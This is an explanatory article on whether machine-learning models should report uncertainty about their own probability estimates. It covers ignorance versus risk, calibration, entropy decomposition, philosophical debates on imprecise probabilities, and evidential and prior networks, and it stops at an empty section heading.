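# Should AI models report uncertainty about their own probability estimates?

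## Two meanings of "50 percent": ignorance and risk

Many machine learning models answer a question with a probability. A medical classifier may give a 30% chance that a scan shows disease, and a language model may give an 80% chance that its answer to a trivia question is correct. Uncertainty quantification is the field that studies how to produce such numbers and how far to trust them. A model may output 50% because the outcome is a toss-up or because the model has no relevant information, and the number is the same in both cases. One of the field's older disputes is whether the model should also report which case applies. Researchers who think it should disagree about the form of the report.

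### Two models of one coin

Suppose two models predict whether a coin will land heads. One, the informed model, learned from 10,000 earlier flips of the coin, half of them heads. The other, the blank model, had no flips to learn from. Both give heads a probability of 50%.

That 50% is a first-order probability, the single probability a model gives to an outcome. A model can also have a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over what the first-order probability should be. For an event with two outcomes, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), where a and b work like running counts of heads and tails. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it narrows as the counts grow. The blank model's distribution is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so a coin that lands heads 3% of the time is as plausible as one that lands heads half the time. Each observed head adds one to a and each tail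 adds one to b, so the informed model's distribution is roughly Beta(5000, 5000). Its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is about 0.005, which puts about 95% of the distribution between 0.49 and 0.51. For questions with more than two possible answers, the standard choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta to more than two classes.

If one more flip lands heads, the blank model updates to Beta(2, 1) and its probability of heads rises to 67%, while the informed model's probability rises by about 0.005 of a percentage point.

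Most real cases lie between the two. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013; first published in the 1980s) compares an ordinary coin with one minted in an unscrupulous gambler's basement. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the gambler's coin is fair, a 10% chance that it is loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance that it is loaded to land heads only 40% of the time. The mean probability of heads is still 50%, but most people would state it less confidently than they would for the ordinary coin.

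The informed model's uncertainty is nearly all risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the right probability. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from what the model has not learned, and more data or knowledge could reduce it. The blank model has both, since the next flip would usually still be uncertain even if it learned the coin's bias. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of ignorance without risk: whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might put 50% on each, and a dictionary would settle it. The paper also cites the statistician Ronald Fisher, who held that not knowing the chances of events and knowing them to be equal are "two quite different states of knowledge".

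Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or risk depends on what the model has to work with. Pearl points out that anyone who knew the exact position and momentum of a tossed coin could predict the result with near certainty, and would then count the uncertainty as ignorance of the starting conditions. People treat it as risk because they don't ordinarily expect to measure those conditions. Similarly, two classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when a classifier also has a second. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that the terms "ignorance" and "risk" make sense only relative to a given set of inputs, outcomes and candidate models.

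### Why calibration does not tell them apart

The usual test of a probability is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, explain it with a system that reads eye scans. If the system is calibrated, half of the scans it rates as 50% likely to show disease do show it, as do 80% of those it rates as 80% likely. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, because a single prediction has no frequency to compare it with.

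Testing the two coin models requires many coins. Suppose the informed model gets 1,000 coins that its records show to be fair, and the blank model gets 1,000 new coins from a mint that produces every bias from 0% to 100% equally often, with nothing on the coins to show which is which. Each model outputs 50% for every coin. If every coin is flipped once, each batch yields about 500 heads, so both models are calibrated, even though the blank model's figure is wrong for almost every coin it meets. The blank model would not be calibrated if it met only coins that land heads 70% of the time, but here the biases average out to 50%. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to grouping, since a calibrated predictor may lump together inputs with different true probabilities as long as its output matches their average.

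*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a model puts a 50% chance on a broken bone needing a cast. The X-ray may be ambiguous, so that doctors would split over it, or it may be clear to any doctor but not to the model. With one label per image, the labels come out half and half in both situations, and no amount of such data will separate them. A second, independent label for each image does separate them, because doctors disagree about half the time on the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones. A second flip separates the two sets of coins in the same way, since the two results match for about 500 of the fair coins but about 667 of the mixed ones. Many outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and can't be tested this way.

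Giving a model a second-order output does not by itself cure the problem. *Can we trust our models?*, a 2026 paper on such outputs, notes that *Can we trust our models?* (2026) 

is a question to put to each second-order prediction separately, since two predictions can share a mean and differ in spread. Suppose coins with a narrow distribution around 50% land heads 60% of the time, and coins with a wide one land heads 40% of the time. Pool them in equal numbers and the 50% looks calibrated, though it is wrong for both groups.

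Scoring the forecasts does not help either. A proper scoring rule is a score that a forecaster optimizes, in expectation, by reporting what it believes, and developers commonly train probabilistic models on such rules. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. A forecaster who believes p and reports q expects a penalty of

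p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is smallest when q equals p. Both coin models therefore do best by reporting 0.5, and both then pay exactly 0.25 on every flip, heads or tails. The width of the Beta distribution never enters the formula.

### Splitting the uncertainty

If a model does supply a second-order distribution, there is a standard way to divide its uncertainty into two amounts. It uses entropy, which for a two-way event with probability p is

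H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 at certainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the split as follows:

- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction, H(E[p]).
- Risk is the mean of the entropies, E[H(p)].
- Ignorance is the difference, H(E[p]) − E[H(p)].

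Someone who knew p would have no ignorance left, so the entropy at that value would be all risk. The risk term averages this entropy over the possible values of p because nobody knows which is right. The difference between the total entropy and this average is the mutual information, which measures how much, on average, learning the coin's true bias would reduce uncertainty about the next flip.

The blank model's Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 0.5, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Averaging H(p) evenly over all values from 0 to 1 gives 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits of risk, which leaves 0.28 bits of ignorance. The informed model's total is also 1 bit, but its distribution is concentrated near 0.5, where entropy is almost flat. Its mean entropy is therefore almost 1 bit, which leaves only about 0.00007 bits of ignorance.

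| Second-order distribution | Total (bits) | Risk | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model, Beta(5000, 5000) | 1 | 0.99993 | 0.00007 |
| Gambler's coin: 80% fair, 10% at 0.6, 10% at 0.4 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| Blank model, Beta(1, 1) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Coin with two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model with no data scores only 0.28 for ignorance, which may seem too low, and this is one of Wimmer and colleagues' objections to the split. In *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) instead divide the number of classes by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters, which gives 1 for the model with no data and 0.0002 for the informed one. The entropy split is still the common default, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes it as standard for choosing which examples to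 label next, deciding when a model should abstain, and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model was trained on.

The same arithmetic works for an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. Developers treat disagreement among the models as ignorance. If two models both output 50%, there is 1 bit of risk and no ignorance. If one outputs 90% and the other 10%, the mean is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit. But each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, which counts as risk, and the remaining 0.53 bits count as ignorance.

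Researchers often grade an ignorance score by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use the AUROC for this in *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods. The AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case (here, an unfamiliar input) above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### What a model could report, and to whom

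A model can report uncertainty about its own probability estimate as a distribution, as a range or in words. The distribution gives the most detail, and anyone who wants a single probability can still take its mean.

A range, or probability interval, gives a lower and an upper probability for one outcome. The informed model might report 49% to 51%, the blank model 0% to 100%, and the gambler's coin would get 40% to 60%. The coin's range omits the information that the coin is probably fair. A range generalizes to a credal set, which is a set of admissible probability distributions with no weights. Without weights there is no automatic mean, so the user needs a further rule for making decisions. Suppose a ticket costs 45 cents and pays a dollar if the gambler's coin lands heads. The ticket is worth buying at the mean probability of 50%, but a cautious buyer who uses the worst case in the range,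 40%, would turn it down.

Verbalized confidence is the confidence a language model states in its output, as a number or in words. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that a phrase such as "I am not sure" may prompt a user to verify an answer but does little to help the user judge how doubtful it is. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes that imprecise words can be an advantage on topics where no precise probability is available. Words can also give the reason for a forecast. "The coin is fair" and "I have no record of this coin" both fit a 50% forecast, but they call for different responses.

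An overseer, the person or program that decides what happens to a model's output, chooses among those responses. The overseer can accept the output and act on it, check it by gathering more information, defer by passing the case to a human or another system, or stop the system. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant if a decision has to be made at once and nobody else can make it. Often, though, the overseer can refuse to decide or delay. With the ambiguous X-ray, a second look at the same image will probably not help, and the sensible course may be to accept the 50% and weigh the harm of a needless cast against the harm of an untreated fracture. With the X-ray that is hard only for the model, a radiologist could settle the question in a minute. Stopping suits cases further from anything in the training data. Rudner and Toner imagine a self-driving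 car that was trained on the roads of San Francisco and meets snow in Boston, and suggest that a vehicle could sound an alarm in a situation it cannot handle.

How much this matters in practice depends partly on reliance, meaning how far a person follows the model's advice, right or wrong. It also depends on whether more information is worth getting and whether the model describes its own ignorance accurately.

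There are four main positions on these questions. On one view, a single calibrated probability is enough. Pearl argues that ordinary probability models already contain the distinction between sure and unsure judgments, and that someone forced to bet on the suspect coin would bet as though it were fair. Sensoy and colleagues favor evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output the parameters of a second-order distribution in a single pass. Supporters of ensembles prefer to train several models and measure ignorance by how much they disagree. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) proposes prompting language models to express their uncertainty as imprecise probabilities, and others extend this approach to stated reasons.

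## The case for reporting one calibrated probability

Someone who must bet once on either of the two coins has no use for the width of its second-order distribution. Suppose a bet gives a utility of w if the coin lands heads and l if it lands tails. For a known bias p, the expected utility is pw + (1 − p)l. A bettor who doesn't know p averages this over the second-order distribution, and because the expression is linear in p, the average is

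E[p]w + (1 − E[p])l.

The expected utility of a bet on a coin depends only on the mean of the distribution over its probability of heads. A bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 1 on tails has an expected value of 0 under both Beta(1, 1) and Beta(5000, 5000), so both lead to the same decision. A dislike of losing money doesn't change this, because the utilities already include it, and a bettor who hates losing assigns the same large negative utility to a loss on either coin.

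The spread matters if a payoff depends on two flips of the same coin. A ticket that pays 1 if both land heads is worth E[p²], where p is the coin's chance of heads. That is 1/3 for the blank model and almost exactly 1/4 for the informed one. But "two heads in a row" is an ordinary event, so a Bayesian (someone who holds that rational beliefs are probabilities and change with evidence by the rules of probability) can state its probability too. Kyburg generalizes this point in *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013; first presented in 1987), showing that an ordinary joint distribution can always replace higher-order probabilities, even when the lower level consists of frequencies and the upper level of degrees of belief.

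### Pearl's contingencies

Pearl questions what a second-order probability could describe. Probabilities normally apply to statements that someone can verify, such as "the coin will land heads". Once the coin has landed, the probability of heads is 1 or 0, and the result doesn't show that 50% was the right figure beforehand. Pearl also finds it odd to suppose that a mind has one thermometer for its certainty about events and another for the reliability of the first.

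Pearl's solution comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Being unsure of a probability means knowing of conditions, which Pearl calls contingencies, that are fairly likely to hold and would change the probability a good deal if they did. With the gambler's coin, the contingencies are that someone loaded it toward heads or toward tails. A coin from one's pocket could also be loaded, but that is so unlikely that it hardly affects the estimate.

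Pearl borrows a football example to show that the spread around a probability doesn't require a separate judgment. A team's chance of winning depends on whether its star player escapes suspension (a 40% chance), whether the field is dry (70%) and whether the players get a promised bonus (20%). The team wins 40% of the time if all three go against it, and each one that goes its way adds ten points. Averaging over the eight combinations gives a 53% chance of a win, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points that follows from the same figures. If a committee member then confirms that the star will play, and a weather report favors a wet field by 4 to 1, the chance of a win rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) expresses the idea mathematically, treating higher-order probabilities as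 conditional expectations "derived entirely from the original model".

It is hard to decide what counts as a contingency. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread. Pearl imagines a hidden bell that rings if and only if the coin lands heads. Hearing it would raise the probability of heads to 1, but nobody becomes less sure of the 50% on learning that the bell exists. He therefore counts as contingencies only the direct causes of the event and of whatever the reasoner has already observed. This rule fits most people's intuitions, but it makes the spread depend on how the modeler drew the causal diagram. Pearl accepts this, noting that reversing an arrow changes the confidence even when the joint distribution stays the same.

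Pearl accepts that people convey real information when they state a range, and denies only that this information needs its own notation. His argument is about what a reasoner has to store, and it doesn't settle what the reasoner should tell others. A reader given only "53%" cannot work out the 7.8 points or learn that the suspension is worth a phone call. Also, a neural network that turns a scan into a number usually has no explicit list of causes to vary.

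### Elga's two bets

The philosopher Adam Elga argues in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational agent always has an exact probability, however thin the evidence. He imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste from a bag. Many philosophers would say that this evidence supports only a range, such as 10% to 80%, for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga's argument against them requires only that each perfectly rational agent have an exact figure, so two such agents may have different figures on the same evidence.

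Let H be any uncertain claim. Someone offers two bets on it, one straight after the other, and announces both in advance:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Suppose Bet A loses $10 if a claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, while Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5, so an agent who cares only about money should never refuse both. An agent with an exact probability for the claim never will, because Bet A has a positive expected value below 60% and Bet B has one above 40%. But for an agent with a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of Bet A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet B from −$7.50 to $10. The natural conclusion is that each bet is optional, which lets the agent turn down both.

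Elga considers several ways to fix the problem. The agent could bet using the midpoint of the range, 45%, but would then have to value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin to justify an exact probability should also doubt an exact price. Another proposal is that refusing Bet A could narrow the agent's range to between 60% and 80%, which would make Bet B attractive, but refusing a bet provides no evidence about H. The agent could also plan to take Bet B after refusing Bet A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga objects that Bet A is over by then and doesn't affect what Bet B pays.

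One rule that escapes Elga's argument is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected value, which Sahlin and Weirich defend in *Unsharp sharpness*. An agent who follows this rule and looks ahead can see that accepting Bet A will lead to accepting Bet B, for a sure $5, while refusing Bet A will lead to refusing Bet B, for nothing. Elga concedes this in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). Bradley and Steele object in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga demands too much consistency across a sequence of choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) adds that even if no decision rule worked, ranges might still describe belief correctly.

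The worst-case rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Roger White. Suppose a bettor has no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who does know writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting the true one on the heads side, and paints over the heads and tails markings. The coin is tossed, and before the bettor looks at it, the probability of heads is exactly 50%. If the bettor then sees the claim, the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The probability of heads is now the probability of the claim, which for this bettor is anything from 0% to 100%. The same range applies if the bettor sees the negation. Now suppose a 45-cent ticket pays a dollar on heads. A worst-case bettor would buy it before looking, for an expected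 gain of 5 cents, but refuse it afterward, and so would pay up to 5 cents not to look.

Elga's argument applies to probability intervals and credal sets, and only if the agent has nothing else to act on. A model that reported a range next to its mean could still use the mean to decide which bets to take. The argument doesn't count against a second-order distribution that has weights, because the weights determine a mean. Beta(1, 1) has a mean of 50%, at which each of Elga's bets has an expected value of $2.50, so the blank model would take both.

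### Nothing to check the report against

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman raises a practical objection to second-order reports in *Calibration "resolves" epistemic uncertainty* (2024). A developer can compare first-order probabilities with outcomes, but has no samples from a distribution over probabilities, because there is "no such distribution beyond our conception of it". Someone who acts on a prediction alone can do no better than treat a calibrated probability as the true one. If predictions are judged by average loss, adding a second-order report does not improve the score. Hullman also cites work by Viktor Bengs and colleagues, who proved that no loss function rewards honest reports of second-order uncertainty the way proper scoring rules reward honest first-order probabilities.

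The second-order distribution may also be as doubtful as the probability it describes. The blank model's flat Beta(1, 1) is an assumption about how mints make coins that someone could reasonably doubt. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why the second level should be certain if the first is not. Adding a third level only raises the same question about that level. A small error in a second-order distribution can also change a decision, just as a small error in a probability can.

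These are good reasons to distrust a particular second-order report, but weaker reasons to omit such reports altogether. Hullman herself thinks that stating sources of uncertainty explicitly has scientific value because it helps people communicate their beliefs and find out what went wrong. A second-order report can also be checked when an event repeats, as when several doctors label the same X-ray.

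### What a free flip is worth

In the opening argument, the bettor had to bet at once. Suppose instead that the bettor can first watch one flip of the coin for free, and then either stake 1 at even odds on heads or tails or not bet. Without that flip, every option has an expected value of 0 for both coins.

With the blank model's coin, a head raises the probability of heads to 2/3 and a tail lowers it to 1/3. Either way, the bettor can now back a side with a 2/3 chance of winning, so the free flip is worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the stake. With the informed model's coin, a head raises the probability only to 5001/10001, so the flip is worth 1/10001 of the stake.

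The spread fixes these values exactly. For a coin with a mean of 50%, the chance of a second head after a first is E[p²]/E[p], or 2E[p²]. A bet on heads is then worth

2 × 2E[p²] − 1 = 4(E[p²] − 1/4) = 4 Var(p),

and by symmetry a bet on tails after a tail is worth the same. So one flip is worth four times the variance of the second-order distribution, which was the very quantity that dropped out of the single bet.

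| Coin | Chance of heads after one head | Value of one flip | Value of knowing the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed model, Beta(5000, 5000) | 50.005% | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Gambler's coin | 50.4% | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| Blank model, Beta(1, 1) | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The last column gives the most that any number of flips could be worth. If a flip cost 0.10, the bettor should buy one for the blank model's coin but not for the gambler's, because even knowing the exact bias of the gambler's coin would be worth less than 0.10. All four coins start at 50%, so a bettor who knew only that number could not tell which flips to buy. Any decision-maker who can wait, look or ask before acting has the same problem.

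A defender of single probabilities can correctly answer that the calculation used only ordinary conditional probabilities, such as the 2/3 after a head. Pearl makes the same point. If the system that holds the model also decides whether to look, it already has the probabilities it needs. But anyone else making that decision needs the conditional probabilities, or some summary of them, as well as the 50%.

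A wide spread around a probability does not guarantee that gathering more information is worthwhile. Pearl discusses a patient with a 10% chance of gastric cancer, where a specialist would normally ask more questions before deciding on an endoscopy. If the patient refuses to answer, asking becomes useless, even though the specialist is no surer of the 10% than before. Likewise, the value of passing the case to someone else depends on how much more that person knows.

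### Weight, ambiguity and ranges

The idea that a probability needs a second measure alongside it is much older than machine learning. In *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence from its amount. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds to what he called the weight of the argument. He wrote that after much thought he remained unsure how important the question was, and that people can compare the weights of two arguments only in a restricted class of cases.

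A distribution can widen as evidence accumulates, so its width doesn't quite measure the weight of evidence behind a probability. In a Beta distribution, the closest measure of weight is the total count, a + b, which grows with every coin flip. Suppose a model starts with a uniform prior and sees nine heads in nine flips. It then has Beta(10, 1), with a mean of 91% and a standard deviation of 8 points. If the tenth flip lands tails, the mean drops to 83% and the standard deviation rises to 10 points. Conflicting evidence can also widen a probability range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favors heads and the other that it favors tails. The range is wide because the witnesses disagree, not because evidence is lacking.

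The economist Daniel Ellsberg went further and denied that the mean is enough to decide even a single bet. In his example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people don't mind which color they bet on but prefer to draw from the first urn. If these preferences reveal their probabilities, they must think red and black are each less than 50% likely in the second urn, which is impossible because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

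Another version uses a single urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, since they know the chance of red. Yet they would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", again because they know the chance. If the colors have probabilities r, b and y, the first choice implies r > b. The second implies b + y > r + y, so b > r, which contradicts the first.

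In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) took such choices as evidence against the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, under which a rational person's choices always reveal a single set of probabilities. He described the behavior as deliberate and orderly, with people acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates suggest. But he also reports that Howard Raiffa, a leading decision theorist, thought people might just need more training in the axioms. Later critics suggested that the choices reflect distrust of anyone who offers a bet on an urn with hidden contents. Some experiments have also found the pattern to be less common than its fame suggests.

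A second-order distribution alone does not justify Ellsberg's choices. Any distribution that treats blue and yellow alike gives blue a mean probability of 1/3, the same as red, so someone who maximizes expected utility will not care whether they are betting on red or blue. Defending the preference for red also requires changing the decision rule. The free flip argument does not require this change, so it is a safer argument for reporting a spread.

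The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley held that someone may refuse both sides of a bet. An agent with a single probability can't do that, because whenever one side has a negative expected value, the other has a positive one. Levi held that declining to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" that any number would be arbitrary. Walley thought that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little information, and that clever reasoning can't make up for the lack of it.

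Levi and Walley both accepted drawbacks in their theories. Elga notes that Levi saw that his theory permits an agent to refuse both Bet A and Bet B, and embraced the result. Walley's difficulty is that an agent may be unable to learn from evidence. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and the agent's probability that it is 60% is the whole range from 0% to 100%. After a thousand flips, or any other number, the range is still 0% to 100%, because it always includes starting probabilities too close to 0% or 100% for that many flips to overcome. Walley granted that such total ignorance is of little practical use, and recommended starting with a slightly narrower range.

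A range can also hide differences that a distribution would show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches devised by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, the forecaster knows that the players are evenly matched. In the second, the forecaster has never heard of either player. In the third, the forecaster knows that one player is far better but not which. The distribution for a given player's chance of winning would be narrow and centered around 50% in the first match, broad in the second, and peaked near 0% and 100% in the third. The last two matches might get much the same range, but a few minutes of play would reveal far more about who will win the third.

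### Reporting how far a probability would move

A middle view keeps the single probability and adds a statement of how much it would change with more evidence. Philosophers call this property resilience. Gregory Lewis's *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020) recommends this approach for everyday forecasting. A forecaster might put the chance of a famine in South Sudan at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by about 6 points. Lewis prefers this to "roughly 10%" or "fairly unlikely" because rounding loses information. Sorting forecasts into seven bins worsened even mediocre forecasters' Brier scores. He allows that the extra words are not worth adding for trivial matters, such as when one will be back from the shops.

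For the coins, the blank model would report "50%, and one more flip would move it by 17 points", while the informed model would report a move of 0.005 points. This gives the value of the free flip, since at even odds the gain is twice the size of the move. Only the size of the move is predictable, not its direction, because a forecaster who expected the figure to rise on average should already have raised it.

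Bayesians can accept a report that gives one probability and says how much new evidence would change it, because their own conditional probabilities already determine those changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents resilience, the stability of a probability under new evidence, as a reply open to defenders of precise probabilities, but adds that it cannot justify preferring to bet on a coin whose bias is known over one whose bias is unknown. Levi and Walley would still want to be allowed to decline the bet.

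An observer can also check a model's reported resilience, meaning how far it expects new evidence to move its probability, by supplying the evidence and measuring the change. But a stubborn forecaster who ignores new evidence would pass this check by correctly predicting no movement, however wrong the original figure. The model also has to specify which evidence it means. Watching a coin land would move a 50% forecast of heads to 0% or 100%, while an hour spent thinking about the coin might not move it at all.

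## The case for training a network to output its own ignorance

For a coin, the counts in the Beta distribution determine how far the next flip will move the probability, but a neural network that reads scans has no such counts. Its last step is usually the softmax function, which exponentiates a raw score for each class and divides each result by their sum. The sum is then lost, so exponentiated scores of 1, 1 and 1 give the same probabilities as exponentiated scores of 21, 21 and 21.

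*Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) points out that these exponentials could already serve as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution whose mean is the softmax output. But ordinary training scores only the mean, so the sum of the exponentials has no meaning. Training a network to report its own ignorance therefore requires a different loss, and most work in evidential deep learning has gone into finding one.

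### From evidence to ignorance

In the method of Sensoy and colleagues, the network replaces softmax with a function that cannot go below zero. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For each of K classes, the network outputs an amount of evidence, e ≥ 0.
2. Adding 1 to each amount gives the Dirichlet parameters, α = e + 1.
3. S is the sum of the α's.
4. The probability of a class is its α divided by S.
5. Ignorance is K/S.

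The scheme comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a reasoner assign some belief to "any of these" instead of dividing all of it among the options. The belief in each class is e/S, and the remaining share, K/S, is ignorance, or belief not assigned to any one class.

Here are three possible outputs for a problem with three classes. The last column treats the evidence as real counts and shows how one more observation of the first class would change that class's probability.

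| Evidence | S | Class probabilities | Ignorance | First class after one more observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 → 0.50 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 63 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| (27, 0, 0) | 30 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.933 → 0.935 |

The first two rows repeat the blank and informed coin models with three classes instead of two. The third row strongly favors one class but has twice the ignorance of the second, because it is based on 27 units of evidence instead of 60.

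The network learns to produce the units from patterns, so they are not counts of anything in the training data. In an example from Sensoy and colleagues, the network may learn to treat a large circle in an image of a handwritten digit as evidence for a zero. Sixes with the same circle are counterexamples, and training on them should reduce the evidence that the circle produces.

### What the loss rewards

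Training data contain labels but no correct values of S, so the loss has to shape the evidence indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error that a set of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet would incur on average. With y equal to 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p the mean probability of each class, this comes to

Σ [(y − p)² + p(1 − p)/(S + 1)].

The first part of the loss is the error of the mean prediction, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the error falls when the true class gains evidence or the strongest wrong class loses it. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found they produced excessive evidence and made training less stable.

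On its own, this loss is flawed because a network can lower it by outputting more evidence without improving the prediction. Whichever class is correct, the loss is 0.83 for an output of (0, 0, 0) and 0.68 for an output of (20, 20, 20).

The remedy is a penalty that pulls evidence toward zero. It resets the α of the true class to 1 and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet is from the flat one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If the first class is correct, the output (27, 0, 0) has no penalty and a total loss of 0.01. If the second class is correct, the loss is 1.81 for the error plus a penalty of 4.11. With these values, giving 27 units of evidence to a class results in a lower average loss than giving no evidence only if the class is right at least 86% of the time.

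The penalty starts at zero and reaches full weight after ten passes through the data. If it started at full weight, the network might settle on the flat distribution for images that it could have learned to classify later. At full weight, it also penalizes valid evidence that the classes are equally likely. For example, the penalty for evidence of (20, 20, 20) is about 3.25 whatever the label.

### The first experiments

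Sensoy and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on small image classifiers and found little or no loss of accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network trained this way classified 99.3% of test images correctly, against 99.4% for an ordinary network. On five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 83%, compared with 76% for the ordinary network and 79% for an ensemble.

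In one demonstration, the experimenters rotated a handwritten 1 through 180 degrees. The ordinary network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each time. The evidential network's reported ignorance rose steeply from about 50 degrees. The experimenters also tested the digit classifiers on images of letters, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers on the five classes left out of training. In both tests the evidential network's probabilities were closer to uniform than those of the other methods. Its wrong answers were also much less confident on images altered to fool it. However, a method based on dropout, which averages many runs of one network with random parts switched off, classified more of the altered digits correctly.

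To keep the comparison fair, the experimenters scored every method by the entropy of its mean prediction instead of K/S, which the other methods didn't have. The results therefore show that the probabilities flattened on unfamiliar inputs, but not that K/S can separate unfamiliar inputs from toss-ups, which also have flat probabilities.

### Prior networks: practice on unfamiliar inputs

Malinin and Gales took on that harder task in the same year. They wanted a Dirichlet concentrated on one class for a clear image, concentrated on equal probabilities for an ambiguous one, and flat for an unfamiliar one, much like the three outputs in the table. They train their prior network on two sets of inputs. For ordinary training images, the target is a sharp Dirichlet centered near the correct class, with a total α that the developer chooses. For out-of-distribution images, the target is the flat Dirichlet,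 with every α equal to 1. Ambiguous images have no target of their own, so the network has to learn the right output for them from similar images with different labels.

In tests, the prior network detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network or dropout did. The figures below are AUROCs, computed from the spread of the Dirichlet distribution for the prior network and from the entropy of the mean prediction for the other two.

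| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Ordinary network | Dropout | Prior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 0.988 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 0.908 | 0.906 | 0.985 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN scenes | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet objects | 0.887 | 0.892 | 0.946 |

The price was a slightly higher error rate on CIFAR-10, 8.5% instead of 8.0%.

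Malinin and Gales tested the difference between ignorance and risk more directly by adding heavy noise to the digits during both training and testing, so that even familiar images were hard to classify. The ordinary network's entropy then barely separated digits from Omniglot characters, with an AUROC of 0.584, while the spread of the prior network's Dirichlet still scored 0.998. But the prior network's result depended heavily on how its Dirichlet was summarized. Mutual information, the ignorance term in the standard entropy split, scored 0.223 on the same network, far worse than guessing.

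The survey *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) lists many methods that build on this idea. Some change the loss, and one trains a single network to imitate the spread of predictions in an ensemble, so it doesn't need a separate set of unfamiliar images.

### Posterior networks: a fixed budget of evidence

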